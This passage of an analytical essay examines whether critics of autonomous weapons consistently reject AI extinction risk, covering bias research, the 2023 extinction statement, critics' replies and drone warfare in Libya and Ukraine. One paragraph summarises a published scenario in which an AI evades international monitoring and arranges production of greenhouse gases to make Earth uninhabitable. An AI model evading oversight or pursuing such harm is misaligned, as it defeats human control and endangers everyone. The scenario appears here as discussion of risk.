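She explained her decision in the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019). She told readers not to imagine the Terminator, since that would require artificial general intelligence, "basically, a sentient being", which she did not expect in her lifetime. She is therefore one of the few people in these years who clearly held both views, although she gave no reason for her estimate.

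O'Sullivan listed six objections to killer robots: accidents, hacking, decisions nobody can explain, the lack of moral judgement, the speed of machine warfare and the ease of starting wars. Some of them are as speculative as the forecasts she dismissed. She imagined a solar-powered drone that would not shut down when ordered, and a swarm overwhelming a city "in minutes". But in her account the drone malfunctions because of software bugs and has no aims of its own. Under accidents, she also wrote that face recognition often fails more on people with darker skin, so a weapon that used it would put them in greater danger. This argument connected the campaign to research on bias in AI.

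### From Gender Shades to a biased weapon

The best-known evidence for that argument comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. They assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

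| Program | Error rate, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the sample but at least 61 per cent of the errors. The African portraits tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. They found much the same pattern there.

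These numbers measure the accuracy of products on sale in the spring of 2017, not of current ones. Even in 2018, inferring from them that a weapon would be biased required several further assumptions.

A weapon would not usually need to guess anyone's gender, so the gap matters for weapons only if it also exists in tasks such as recognising a particular face or spotting a fighter. Buolamwini and Gebru said this needed more research, though they cited a 2012 finding that face recognition used by American police was less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. But a weapon may rely on heat or movement, and O'Sullivan told Angwin that people in drone images are small and blurred. Such images probably increase the risk to everyone, and it is not obvious that they increase it most for people with darker skin.

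The argument also assumes that armies use systems with the same fault. Maven made this plausible, because the Pentagon was buying from companies that developed commercial image recognition. But an army could train the software on its own footage and test it on different groups before using it.

Software that is bad at recognising a group could endanger its members or spare them, depending on the kind of error it makes. A weapon that wrongly matches a passer-by to a wanted person may kill the passer-by, but one that fails to recognise the wanted person kills nobody. If a weapon scanned 10,000 people from each of two groups and wrongly matched one in 1,000 of the first and one in 100 of the second, it would attack 10 innocent people in the first group and 100 in the second. *Gender Shades* did not measure false matches.

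Even if all these assumptions hold, unequal errors are a reason to improve the weapon or delay its use, but not obviously to ban it permanently. Buolamwini and Gebru recommended more representative data and separate accuracy figures for each group. The same remedies might make a weapon equally accurate for everyone. Ronald Arkin, who wanted a moratorium until robots could meet legal standards, could accept that result.

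Even if a weapon had the same error rate for every group, it would harm some groups more if it scanned them much more often. Buolamwini and Gebru mention that American police were more likely to run face recognition searches on African Americans. A weapon that wrongly matches one person in 1,000, whatever their skin colour, will make ten times as many mistakes in a community where it scans 100,000 people as in one where it scans 10,000. O'Sullivan expected autonomous weapons to harm mainly poor countries and people living under authoritarian governments. Better software would not refute that prediction, because it depends on where governments send the weapons.

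O'Sullivan also feared what accurate AI could do. She told Angwin that AI "classifies things into groups", and that a government could use this to kill people by ethnicity. The academics who supported Google's employees had a similar concern about American drone strikes, in which officials had counted all adult men in an area as militants. Software that identified adult men perfectly would only carry out that policy more efficiently, so the academics wrote that the problem went beyond the accuracy of image analysis. This objection is stronger than the one about error rates, but it is to the people choosing the targets, and *Gender Shades* provides no evidence for it.

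### Digital dehumanisation

The campaign needed an argument that would still hold when the software improved, and from 2021 it increasingly spoke of "digital dehumanisation". Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) defines this as reducing people to data, then using that data to make decisions or take actions that harm them.

The paper puts autonomous weapons at the severe end of a spectrum of automated decisions. Its examples include an exam-grading algorithm that Britain abandoned in 2020 after an outcry, a Swedish system that stopped welfare payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people, and wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition matches. It argues that police and border forces measure a face to decide whether to arrest someone, much as an autonomous weapon uses sensor readings to decide whether to attack. Jones had described a similar spectrum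 in *Digital Dehumanisation* in 2021, with smart houses and predictive policing at the milder end.

This partly restates the older argument about dignity, since even a weapon that never made a mistake would treat people as data. The new claim was that the same process was already harming people. SGI, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the coalition, says the concept presents killer robots as "present-day reality" rather than an "abstract, futuristic problem". Some campaigners evidently valued it as an answer to the old complaint that killer robots were science fiction. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that the concept became a central theme of the campaign's global conference in Costa Rica in February 2023.

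The examples differ in ways that weaken the comparison. A student can appeal a grade. A police officer still decides whether to make an arrest after a face recognition match, so wrongful arrests are better evidence about targeting software than about weapons that attack by themselves. The objection also applies to landmines, so it is not specifically about AI.

In a 2025 submission to the UN, Stop Killer Robots also made the bolder claims that nobody can eliminate bias from AI and that using such systems for force would inevitably do disproportionate harm to marginalised people. The evidence from 2017 was less uniform, since Face++ made slightly fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

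### Whether bias was the critics' own reason

Between 2018 and 2022, campaigners linked a harm they predicted to one that researchers had already measured in a related technology. This probably made the prediction easier for AI ethics researchers to accept, but few of them have said publicly that it persuaded them. O'Sullivan raised six objections, and bias was part of one. Google's employees referred once to "biased and weaponized AI" and wrote mostly about moral responsibility and public trust. The 2018 pledge does not mention bias.

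*Gender Shades* discusses policing and medicine, not weapons, but Gebru objected to the military's influence on AI in two accounts of her views from May 2022. She told The Markup in *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that armed forces interested in autonomous weapons, or large companies seeking profit, had often funded AI research. People then asked how to use the technology for good, which she compared to building a tank and then looking for something helpful to do with it. "Let's not build a tank in the first place," she said at a Stanford lecture that month, as reported in Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022). She objected to who funds AI and what they want it for, which lower error rates would not change.

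## 2023: critics reject the extinction warning and keep their case against weapons

Until 2023, people could campaign against autonomous weapons without saying whether they thought AI could cause human extinction. That became harder on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

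Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody in charge at Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reported that Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta, had said AI researchers mostly responded to such prophecies by "face palming".

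Ten specialists sent comments to the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gives journalists expert opinion. Several thought the warning was a mistake, but for different reasons. Each reason can be tested by applying it to autonomous weapons in 2007, when Noel Sharkey began his campaign, and in 2017, when *Slaughterbots* came out. If the same reason would have led someone to dismiss the weapons, it cannot explain why they accept that danger and reject extinction. The test is a little unfair because the specialists were writing only a few sentences for the press, and someone with a sound position could have argued it badly.

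### Risks that "don't yet exist"

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Sharkey wrote that AI posed many dangers but that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". He pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. He wrote that looking for "risks that don't yet exist or might never exist" distracted people from these problems.

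Taken literally, this would have ruled out his own campaign. In 2007 no army was known to have a mobile weapon that found and attacked people by itself, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The campaign wanted a ban because there was still time to prevent them. A critic in 2007 could also have called killer robots a distraction from remotely piloted drones and landmines, which were already killing people.

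By 2017 the objection was weaker, because a Turkish company had unveiled the Kargu and Paul Scharre accepted that engineers could build the drone in the film. But nobody had a swarm that could attack a city. In 2015, a New Matilda headline had still read *Killer Robots A Few Years Away Says Top UNSW Researcher*.

Other critics gave similar reasons. Tim Miller, who co-directed a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that pandemics, climate change and nuclear war "can happen tomorrow", while a superintelligent machine with its own goals was speculative. In August 2023, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna contrasted wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography with AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. A massacre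 by autonomous drones was also imaginary in 2007, and could not have happened the next day.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had told the BBC, more carefully, that current AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for the disaster scenarios to happen. People can check that claim, but they have to recheck it as AI develops.

Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, replied that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that governments should set up institutions before AI caught them off guard too. Sharkey might have made a similar argument in 2007. Hendrycks also told the BBC that people should not treat present and future risks as competing concerns. None of the critics' short comments offered evidence on whether talk of extinction takes attention away from discrimination.

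### Sharkey's two positions

Sharkey could have given a better defence in 2023 by drawing on his 2020 article for Scientific American. There he wrote that autonomous weapons "are not self-aware, humanoid 'Terminator' robots conspiring to take over" but computer-controlled tanks, planes, ships and submarines. He said he saw the need for human control when he first learned of the plans to build them.

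On this account, there was good evidence in 2007 that autonomous weapons were dangerous, even though nobody had built one. Armies had budgets, published plans and many of the parts, and they wanted the weapons in order to attack people and equipment. In 2023, no institution was planning to exterminate humanity. Sharkey could therefore drop his "don't yet exist" objection to the extinction warning and keep his other objection, that nobody had produced evidence for it.

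This defence is mostly convincing, but plans help him less than they seem to. AI companies did plan to build machines more capable than people, and OpenAI had just suggested that "superintelligence efforts" might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody planned to cause extinction, but the forecasters say it would be an unintended result, so the absence of such a plan is not very reassuring.

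Sharkey also warns about unintended harm. He supports his imagined war of 2040 with two smaller incidents. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' programs kept raising prices in response to each other, and a book that usually sold for about $50 reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone noticed. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe the alarm. Sharkey reasons that secret combat programs could react to each other just as unpredictably and much faster, and warns that humankind could face conflicts "that can barely be imagined today".

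That argument goes from minor, well-documented failures to an unprecedented catastrophe. Many people who fear extinction argue the same way, so Sharkey can hardly object to speculation in general.

The two forecasts still assume very different machines. The technology in the war of 2040 is a more advanced version of what armies were already developing in 2020, and it fails through ordinary faults, jamming and hacking. Extinction by a rogue AI requires a system that can plan better than the people trying to stop it. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds, another contributor to the Science Media Centre's collection, said that AI in 2023 could not reliably construct complex plans. Someone who thought this would remain true for a long time could consistently fear the war and dismiss the takeover. But that position needs revising whenever AI's abilities change.

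### The missing pathway

Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at the University of Bath, complained that the signatories had not described a single scenario that would kill eight billion people. Unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination would not kill everyone, he argued. He noted that US senators had to ask Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, twice for his worst case, and that Altman then said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

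Cristianini developed the point in an article that also appeared as Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. He could not see how most of the eight kinds of risk listed on the Center for AI Safety's website led to extinction. He made an exception for "weaponisation", which he called a real concern, but he meant weapons in general. The centre's main example was using AI to design chemical weapons, and Cristianini pointed out that states had already banned those.

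The psychologist and AI commentator Gary Marcus gave much the same reason a few days later. In *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), he said he was not particularly worried "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete".

This objection would not have applied to autonomous weapons. In 2007 anyone could describe how an armed robot might mistake a civilian for a soldier and shoot. By 2017 Russell had gone through the components one by one in Geneva, and the film showed them working together.

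However, Cristianini wanted a warning to describe the whole pathway to the harm. The pathway to one unlawful killing is short, but killing half a city would require governments to mass-produce the drones, defences to fail and terrorists to obtain a large supply, and Scharre disputed those steps. A critic who applied Cristianini's standard strictly would have accepted the campaign's case about individual killings and asked Russell for more detail about weapons of mass destruction.

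Some people did offer pathways to extinction. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, asked readers of the same Science Media Centre collection to imagine many superintelligent aliens with internet access, who might devise a series of deadly viruses and find a way to have them made. Thomas thought it prudent to treat this as a threat unless someone could prove it impossible. That is a very low standard, since hardly anyone can prove an imagined disaster impossible. Cristianini was right that people who predict extinction should do more than this.

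In 2025 a group of researchers described scenarios for human extinction by AI in Scientific American. In one, an AI evades international monitoring and arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year. This would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for humans. The researchers concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. Among other things, the AI would have to adopt extinction as its objective.

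So critics can no longer say that nobody has specified a pathway to extinction, though they can argue that the known ones are implausible. Scharre had likewise accepted that the drone in *Slaughterbots* was plausible but doubted the rest of the plot.

### Blaming the machine

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, thought technology companies were using talk of extinction to divert attention from their own decisions. She argued that if people see AI itself as the danger, they will try to hold AI accountable and forget the companies that design and deploy it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell (2023)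 cited earlier research on how technologists' attention to a future "just around the corner" excuses them from responsibility for the present.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons could have accepted all of this in 2007 and in 2017. They addressed their demands to governments, armies and manufacturers, and the accountability gap was one of their main complaints. Aitken objected to the extinction warning because it might let people escape responsibility, which was also Robert Sparrow's earlier objection to autonomous weapons. Of the critics' reasons, this one is most clearly connected to the campaign.

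But Aitken also wrote that AI systems are programs "that do what they are programmed to do". If so, there is not much of an accountability gap, because somebody programmed the weapon and somebody launched it. Sparrow's argument depends on the weapon being less predictable than that, so a critic who relies on it has to accept that AI sometimes acts in ways nobody intended. This is also the first step in the argument for extinction, though much more would have to be shown to reach that conclusion.

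Aitken's second complaint, that superintelligent AI is a "familiar plotline" from Hollywood, is not a good reason to reject the extinction warning. In 2007 the humanitarian groups had avoided the issue of killer robots for nearly the same reason. A film may explain why people find an idea compelling, but it isn't evidence for or against the idea.

The warning also did not obviously protect the companies. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University who signed the statement, asked in Information Age whether anyone would let private companies develop nuclear weapons for profit without government oversight. Companies might welcome vague talk of future regulation, and Aitken may have been right about their motives, but those motives have little bearing on how dangerous the technology is.

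### Whose lives are at risk

Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise Google's staff against Project Maven, was running the messaging service Signal by 2023. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes at length from her interview with Slate that year. She said that AI already threatened low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argued that waiting for a danger that also threatened "the most privileged person in the entire world" implied that the harm to everyone else did not matter yet.

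The case for banning autonomous weapons meets part of this test. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argues that weapons are "tools of colonial and imperial power" and that war disproportionately harms minorities and marginalised communities. If armies used autonomous weapons as they had used Predator and Reaper drones, the victims would mostly be people with little influence over Western governments.

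Whittaker was also talking about people whom AI was already harming. Autonomous weapons of the kind the campaign feared had no known victims in 2007, and the campaign did not rely on "digital dehumanisation", its way of linking the weapons to present harms, until 2021. *Slaughterbots* fits her argument especially badly because the victims it shows are members of the US Congress and university students. The film-makers presumably chose them so that influential viewers would imagine themselves as targets.

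Her objection is about priorities, and it leaves open whether extinction could happen. Extinction would also kill the people she was concerned about. A person could agree with everything she said about neglected harms and still think that a small chance of killing everyone deserved some attention. She could reply that governments have limited time and habitually spend it on dangers to the powerful. That seems a fair description of politics, but it would also have been a reason to give killer robots fairly low priority in 2007.

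### People who have answered both questions

Attributing both views to critics as a group is easier than documenting that individual critics hold them, so the table includes only people whose positions on both autonomous weapons and extinction can be dated.

| Person | Danger of autonomous weapons | Risk of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noel Sharkey | Accepts it: called for a binding treaty in Scientific American, 2020 | Rejects it: saw no evidence, 2023 |
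| Toby Walsh | Accepts it: helped lead the 2015 open letter | Doubts it: "not worried", 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | Accepts it: signed the 2015 letter | Rejects it: called the warnings overblown, 2023 |
| Liz O'Sullivan | Accepts it: resigned from Clarifai and joined the campaign, 2019 | Doubts it: expected no artificial general intelligence in her lifetime, 2019 |
| Stuart Russell | Accepts it: presented *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Accepts it: signed the statement, 2023 |
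| Demis Hassabis | Accepts it: signed the pledge, 2018 | Accepts it: signed the statement, 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Accepts it: signed the 2015 letter | Thought it largely irrelevant in 2015; signed the statement, 2023 |

A signature is weaker evidence than an article, because people sign for many reasons, and both Hassabis and LeCun worked for companies with an interest in the subject.

Russell and Hassabis are exceptions because they accept both dangers. Bengio is the most informative case. In 2015 he agreed with Sharkey about both, and by 2023 he had changed his mind about extinction without needing to change it about weapons. This suggests that the two questions are fairly independent.

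Nobody in the table dismisses the danger of autonomous weapons, largely because all seven people were chosen from those who had campaigned against such weapons or signed a letter or pledge about them. The table therefore cannot show how common any combination of views is.

This section omits several people who lack a dated position on both questions. Lucy Suchman and Peter Asaro supported a ban in 2018, and Ronald Arkin wanted a moratorium on the weapons, but neither position shows what they think about extinction. Whittaker has clearly criticized the extinction warning, but her best-known protest was against Maven, which was targeting software, and she demanded that Google build no "warfare technology" of any kind. She would very probably oppose autonomous weapons, but that is an inference and not a dated statement. Information Age placed Timnit Gebru among the leading opponents of the extinction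 story, and she has repeatedly objected to military funding of AI, which is different from supporting a ban.

That leaves O'Sullivan, who had worked on bias in image recognition, as the only person in the table who is clearly an AI ethics critic and holds both views. Sharkey comes close, since he now writes as much about prejudiced algorithms as about robots. Walsh and LeCun are AI researchers who agree with the critics about extinction. Some people do hold both views, but there is less evidence that the most famous AI ethics critics do than their reputations suggest.

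### Effective altruists who doubted the weapons

Some people took AI extinction scenarios seriously but doubted the case against autonomous weapons. When the Future of Life Institute tried in November 2020 to persuade effective altruists to care about these weapons, it admitted that it had not seen a detailed argument against doing so. It had heard claims that the weapons might do more good than harm, that nobody could stop them, and that other causes mattered more. Some people also feared that campaigning would antagonise the US military and reduce their influence over other issues.

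In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, the institute first argued that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing more advanced AI. Both could start an arms race, involved secrecy, and might behave unpredictably. Early versions of each would be dangerous because they were incompetent and later versions because they were competent, which reconciles Sharkey's fear of stupid machines with Russell's fear of capable ones. The institute thought this would be the easiest agreement for rival powers to reach, because most AI researchers already opposed these weapons and few companies yet profited from them.

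It also argued that small drones could be weapons of mass destruction, which it defined as weapons that let one person kill many people with little support. If drones cost $100 each and half fail, each death costs $200. Delivery doubles that to $400, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The institute thought this would be about as cost-effective as a nuclear weapon and far cheaper to develop.

The institute's last argument was about accidental war. It cited estimates that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and that the chance of one in the next few decades was between 0.5 and 20 per cent. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, for example from 5 to 5.5 per cent, the expected number of extra deaths would be between 500,000 (0.1 × 0.005 × 1 billion) and about 140 million (0.1 × 0.2 × 7 billion).

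A sceptical reader replied in the comments with their own calculation. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, so if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over three decades. The reader accepted that a rise of a tenth in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought that estimate was too pessimistic.

The comparison depends on numbers that nobody knows. At the bottom of the institute's range, the 650,000 lives saved would exceed the 500,000 lost. But if there is a 5 per cent chance of a war that kills three billion people, raising that chance to 5.03 per cent would more than cancel the saving. The sceptic offered no evidence that autonomous weapons would cut deaths by a quarter, and the institute offered none that they would raise the risk of nuclear war by a tenth.

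The sceptic's other arguments closely resemble what AI ethics critics say about extinction. Three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested to the sceptic that they were "not so easy or useful". The sceptic also argued that drones that really cost $100 could fly only about 100 metres, and that people had a poor record of predicting what new military technology would do. But the sceptic thought that superintelligent machines would almost certainly make life-and-death decisions one day, and worried that a ban would keep engineers from learning to build such machines safely.

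The institute's author replied that a ban on lethal weapons would leave plenty of other systems to learn from, including non-lethal weapons and defences against autonomous ones. The author also put the burden of proof on whoever creates a new way of killing people, whereas the sceptic had put it on whoever wants a ban. Cristianini later put it on whoever predicts extinction. Each of them took one uncertain forecast seriously and demanded much more evidence for the other, so a general distaste for speculation does not explain their positions.

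### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The critics have mostly kept their views. In June 2025 Gebru was still asking why people were "obsessed with this AGI thing" (Navaroli, 2025, *Through to Thriving*), and she traced the obsession to an ideology rooted in eugenics. She also recalled that her engineering courses had treated the military's role in computing as something nobody needed to question. In July 2026 she told Scientific American that American science most needed to separate research from corporate and military incentives. Neither interview suggests that she had become more worried about extinction.

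Kate Crawford, who in 2018 signed the academics' letter supporting Google's employees, still rejected comparisons between AI and human intelligence in March 2026. In Fortune (2026), she described AI as "statistical probability at scale" but added that these systems were now carrying out tasks in complex environments. She credited AI with much more than Miller had in 2023, when he wrote that the most powerful AI anyone could build "predicts word sequences".

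When The Conversation asked five experts in October 2025 whether AI posed an existential risk, three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, 2025). *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviewed the literature and argued that speculation about the worst possible outcome was hindering the regulation of harms that AI was already causing. Jascha Bareis had also co-edited the collection that accused both campaigners and armies of filling the vague idea of autonomous weapons with stories, so he is suspicious of speculation about these weapons as well as about existential risk.

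Walsh, who has explained his reasons most fully, has consistently opposed autonomous weapons. In a New York Times interview that the NZ Herald republished, he said, "You can't have machines deciding whether humans live or die." In *Written Evidence (AIW0026)* to the House of Lords inquiry on AI in weapons, he called arguments over definitions a distraction and pointed out that UN treaties on nuclear weapons never define such weapons.

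In *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, Walsh (2025) accepted that computers would probably surpass human intelligence and recalled guessing in 2018 that this would happen in 2062. He gave several reasons for staying calm about extinction, none of which was that the danger is too distant to think about. He argued that intelligence tends to bring humility, that companies and other organisations are already more intelligent than any individual but are kept in check by competition, and that governments have regulated dangerous technologies before. He was more concerned about giving AI the power to act, and thought it would be very irresponsible to let it control power grids or make DNA.

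Some of these reasons are hard to reconcile with what Walsh says about weapons. The 2015 letter warned that competition between states would produce an arms race, and ten years later governments had still not negotiated the ban he wanted. He did acknowledge that the incentives to win an AI race were worrying. His point about power is more consistent with his position on weapons, because an army deliberately gives an autonomous weapon the ability to kill.

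Walsh made that distinction clearer in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh ranked five scenarios from least to most probable. He placed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine that turns the planet into paperclips among the least probable. Walsh objected that this scenario confuses intelligence with power, because the machine would need planning permission for its factories and protesters would block the bulldozers.

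This ranking is not good evidence that he changed his mind about whether some scenarios are plausible, because in 2025 he had already treated an attack on infrastructure or an engineered pandemic as less far-fetched than lethal nanomachines. He did admit that AI had recently solved one of the seven most famous problems in mathematics, and that readers might feel less optimistic as a result.

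## 2020 to 2026: autonomous weapons in war and the treaty talks

Critics who backed a ban before 2020 had accepted a forecast, and later wars tested parts of it. Armies now use small drones that steer themselves into a target after the pilot has lost contact. There is much less public evidence that any drone has chosen and attacked a person on its own. Governments were still arguing about whether to write binding rules when the CCW's Review Conference met in November 2026.

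### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from the UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya. In March 2021 the panel reported that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters of Khalifa Haftar's army in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces drove it back. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

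The panel did not say that a Kargu had killed anyone, though some newspapers reported that a machine had decided to kill people for the first time. Because the panel wrote "or", its account leaves open whether Kargus or piloted drones attacked any particular convoy. Its remark about data links describes what the weapon could do, and a Kargu can also fly with a person choosing its targets. The chief executive of STM, the Turkish company that makes the drone, later said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had a commercial reason to say this, so the denial doesn't settle the question.

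Wreckage would not help much in determining whether a Kargu chose its own target, because the same machine leaves the same debris when a pilot chooses. An investigator would need the drone's records or the operator's testimony, and a militia in a civil war is unlikely to hand over either. Most claims about autonomous attacks in Ukraine are hard to verify for the same reason.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

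The armies in Ukraine constantly jam each other's radio signals, and a drone pilot who loses the signal close to the target usually misses. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes two solutions. The drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which has its own drawbacks, or software can take over the steering.

A December 2025 New York Times Magazine report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes one such attack. Piloted drones had missed a Russian position in a warehouse at Borysivka. A drone called the Bumblebee then kept its sensors on the building, adjusted its own heading and speed, and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any soldiers, though a Ukrainian called Lipa expected them to move elsewhere. The magazine reported that both sides were using drones with new autonomous features in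 combat every day along a front of roughly 800 miles.

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Washington think tank CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. It also reports that software that could once recognise a target from 300 metres can now do so from an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

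Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that only steers itself to a target a person has picked is not an autonomous weapon. But the longer it flies alone, the more its final approach resembles the problem that campaigners described, because the situation can change after the target is chosen. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a family to walk into the targeted building.

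Ukraine also uses AI guidance against other drones. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November on Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. These interceptors are more like the Phalanx gun than the drones in *Slaughterbots*, because they target machines in the air.

### Whether a drone has chosen a person

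According to Varenikova, some of the AI systems can single out enemy soldiers. This ability is close to what campaigners feared, but its existence does not show that a drone has used it without a person choosing the target. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, argued in *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. People also had to retrain the software for unfamiliar surroundings.

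*Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* relays a Wall Street Journal report of a case that is harder to classify. Ukrainian units fly small groups of drones with software from the American startup Swarmer, and the drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. An officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times said, "You set the target and they do the rest." The target could be a particular bunker, in which case a person has chosen it and the drones are only dividing up the work, or a wood with soldiers somewhere inside, in which case the drones may be choosing whom to kill.

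News reports from the week of the Geneva conference differed on whether armies were already using autonomous weapons. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that people still controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and that some experts thought weapons able to choose and kill targets by themselves were months away. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, activists said armies had already deployed drones able to strike independently, but only in select instances.

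The Stop Killer Robots campaign was less cautious. In August 2026, its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* stated that autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, and linked to the New York Times Magazine report. However, people had picked the building that the Bumblebee attacked at Borysivka.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to if some describe what a weapon can do and others describe what it has done. The chair of the talks said that the September text goes by what a system can do. If so, a drone that can find and attack soldiers may count as an autonomous weapon even when its pilot picks every target. An army could then be using autonomous weapons even though nobody can show that a machine has chosen a victim, and the public evidence from Ukraine seems roughly to fit that case.

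### Scoring the forecasts

In the table, "occurred" means someone has described actual use in war, and "partly occurred" means a weaker version is in use. Something marked "not documented" may still have happened, since the people best placed to know are soldiers with reasons to keep quiet.

| Forecast | Where it appeared | Evidence by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, cheap armed drones become common weapons | Open letter, 2015 | Daily use in Ukraine and heavy use in Sudan, mostly with pilots | Occurred |
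| Drones make the final approach without an operator | Russell's account of the components, 2015 | The Bumblebee strike; AI-guided interceptors | Occurred |
| Swarms coordinate their own attacks | British defence ministry's estimate for 2025, made in 2011 | Small groups share out an attack on a target that a person sets | Partly occurred |
| Drones find and attack people whom nobody has chosen | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Software can recognise soldiers; claims of independent attacks remain disputed | Not documented |
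| Drones select people by face, ethnicity or another group trait | *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Still described as possible in theory | Not documented |
| Terrorists carry out a mass attack with autonomous drones | *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Small attacks with homemade drones, as in Syria in 2018 | Not documented |

Crediting the forecasters with predicting cheap drones slightly overstates their accuracy. The signatories of the 2015 letter predicted cheap autonomous weapons, but cheap drones with remote pilots spread first. In its report on the outcome in Geneva, NPR cited a UN finding that drones had caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, while people remained "very remotely" in control. Someone who had argued in 2007 that piloted drones deserved more attention than killer robots would have had a good point.

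The forecast that weapons would select victims by group is the closest to what AI ethics researchers study, and it has the least evidence behind it. NPR described a swarm that kills everyone who speaks a certain language, but only as a theoretical possibility. A drone that recognises soldiers already selects a group in a loose sense, but soldiers are lawful targets, unlike the victims in the film.

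Paul Scharre's forecast of larger but still limited attacks by armed groups has been the most accurate so far. Engineers told Stuart Russell in 2015 that autonomous weapons were "18 months, tops" away, which was right only if they meant a prototype. The Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years was less accurate, since by 2025 small drones were steering themselves into targets every day.

Almost none of this evidence was available when the critics formed their views. Noel Sharkey, Toby Walsh, Yann LeCun and Liz O'Sullivan all accepted the danger before Libya and before any AI-guided strikes in the war in Ukraine, so battlefield evidence cannot have first persuaded them, though it may well have made their position easier to keep.

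### The conference of November 2026

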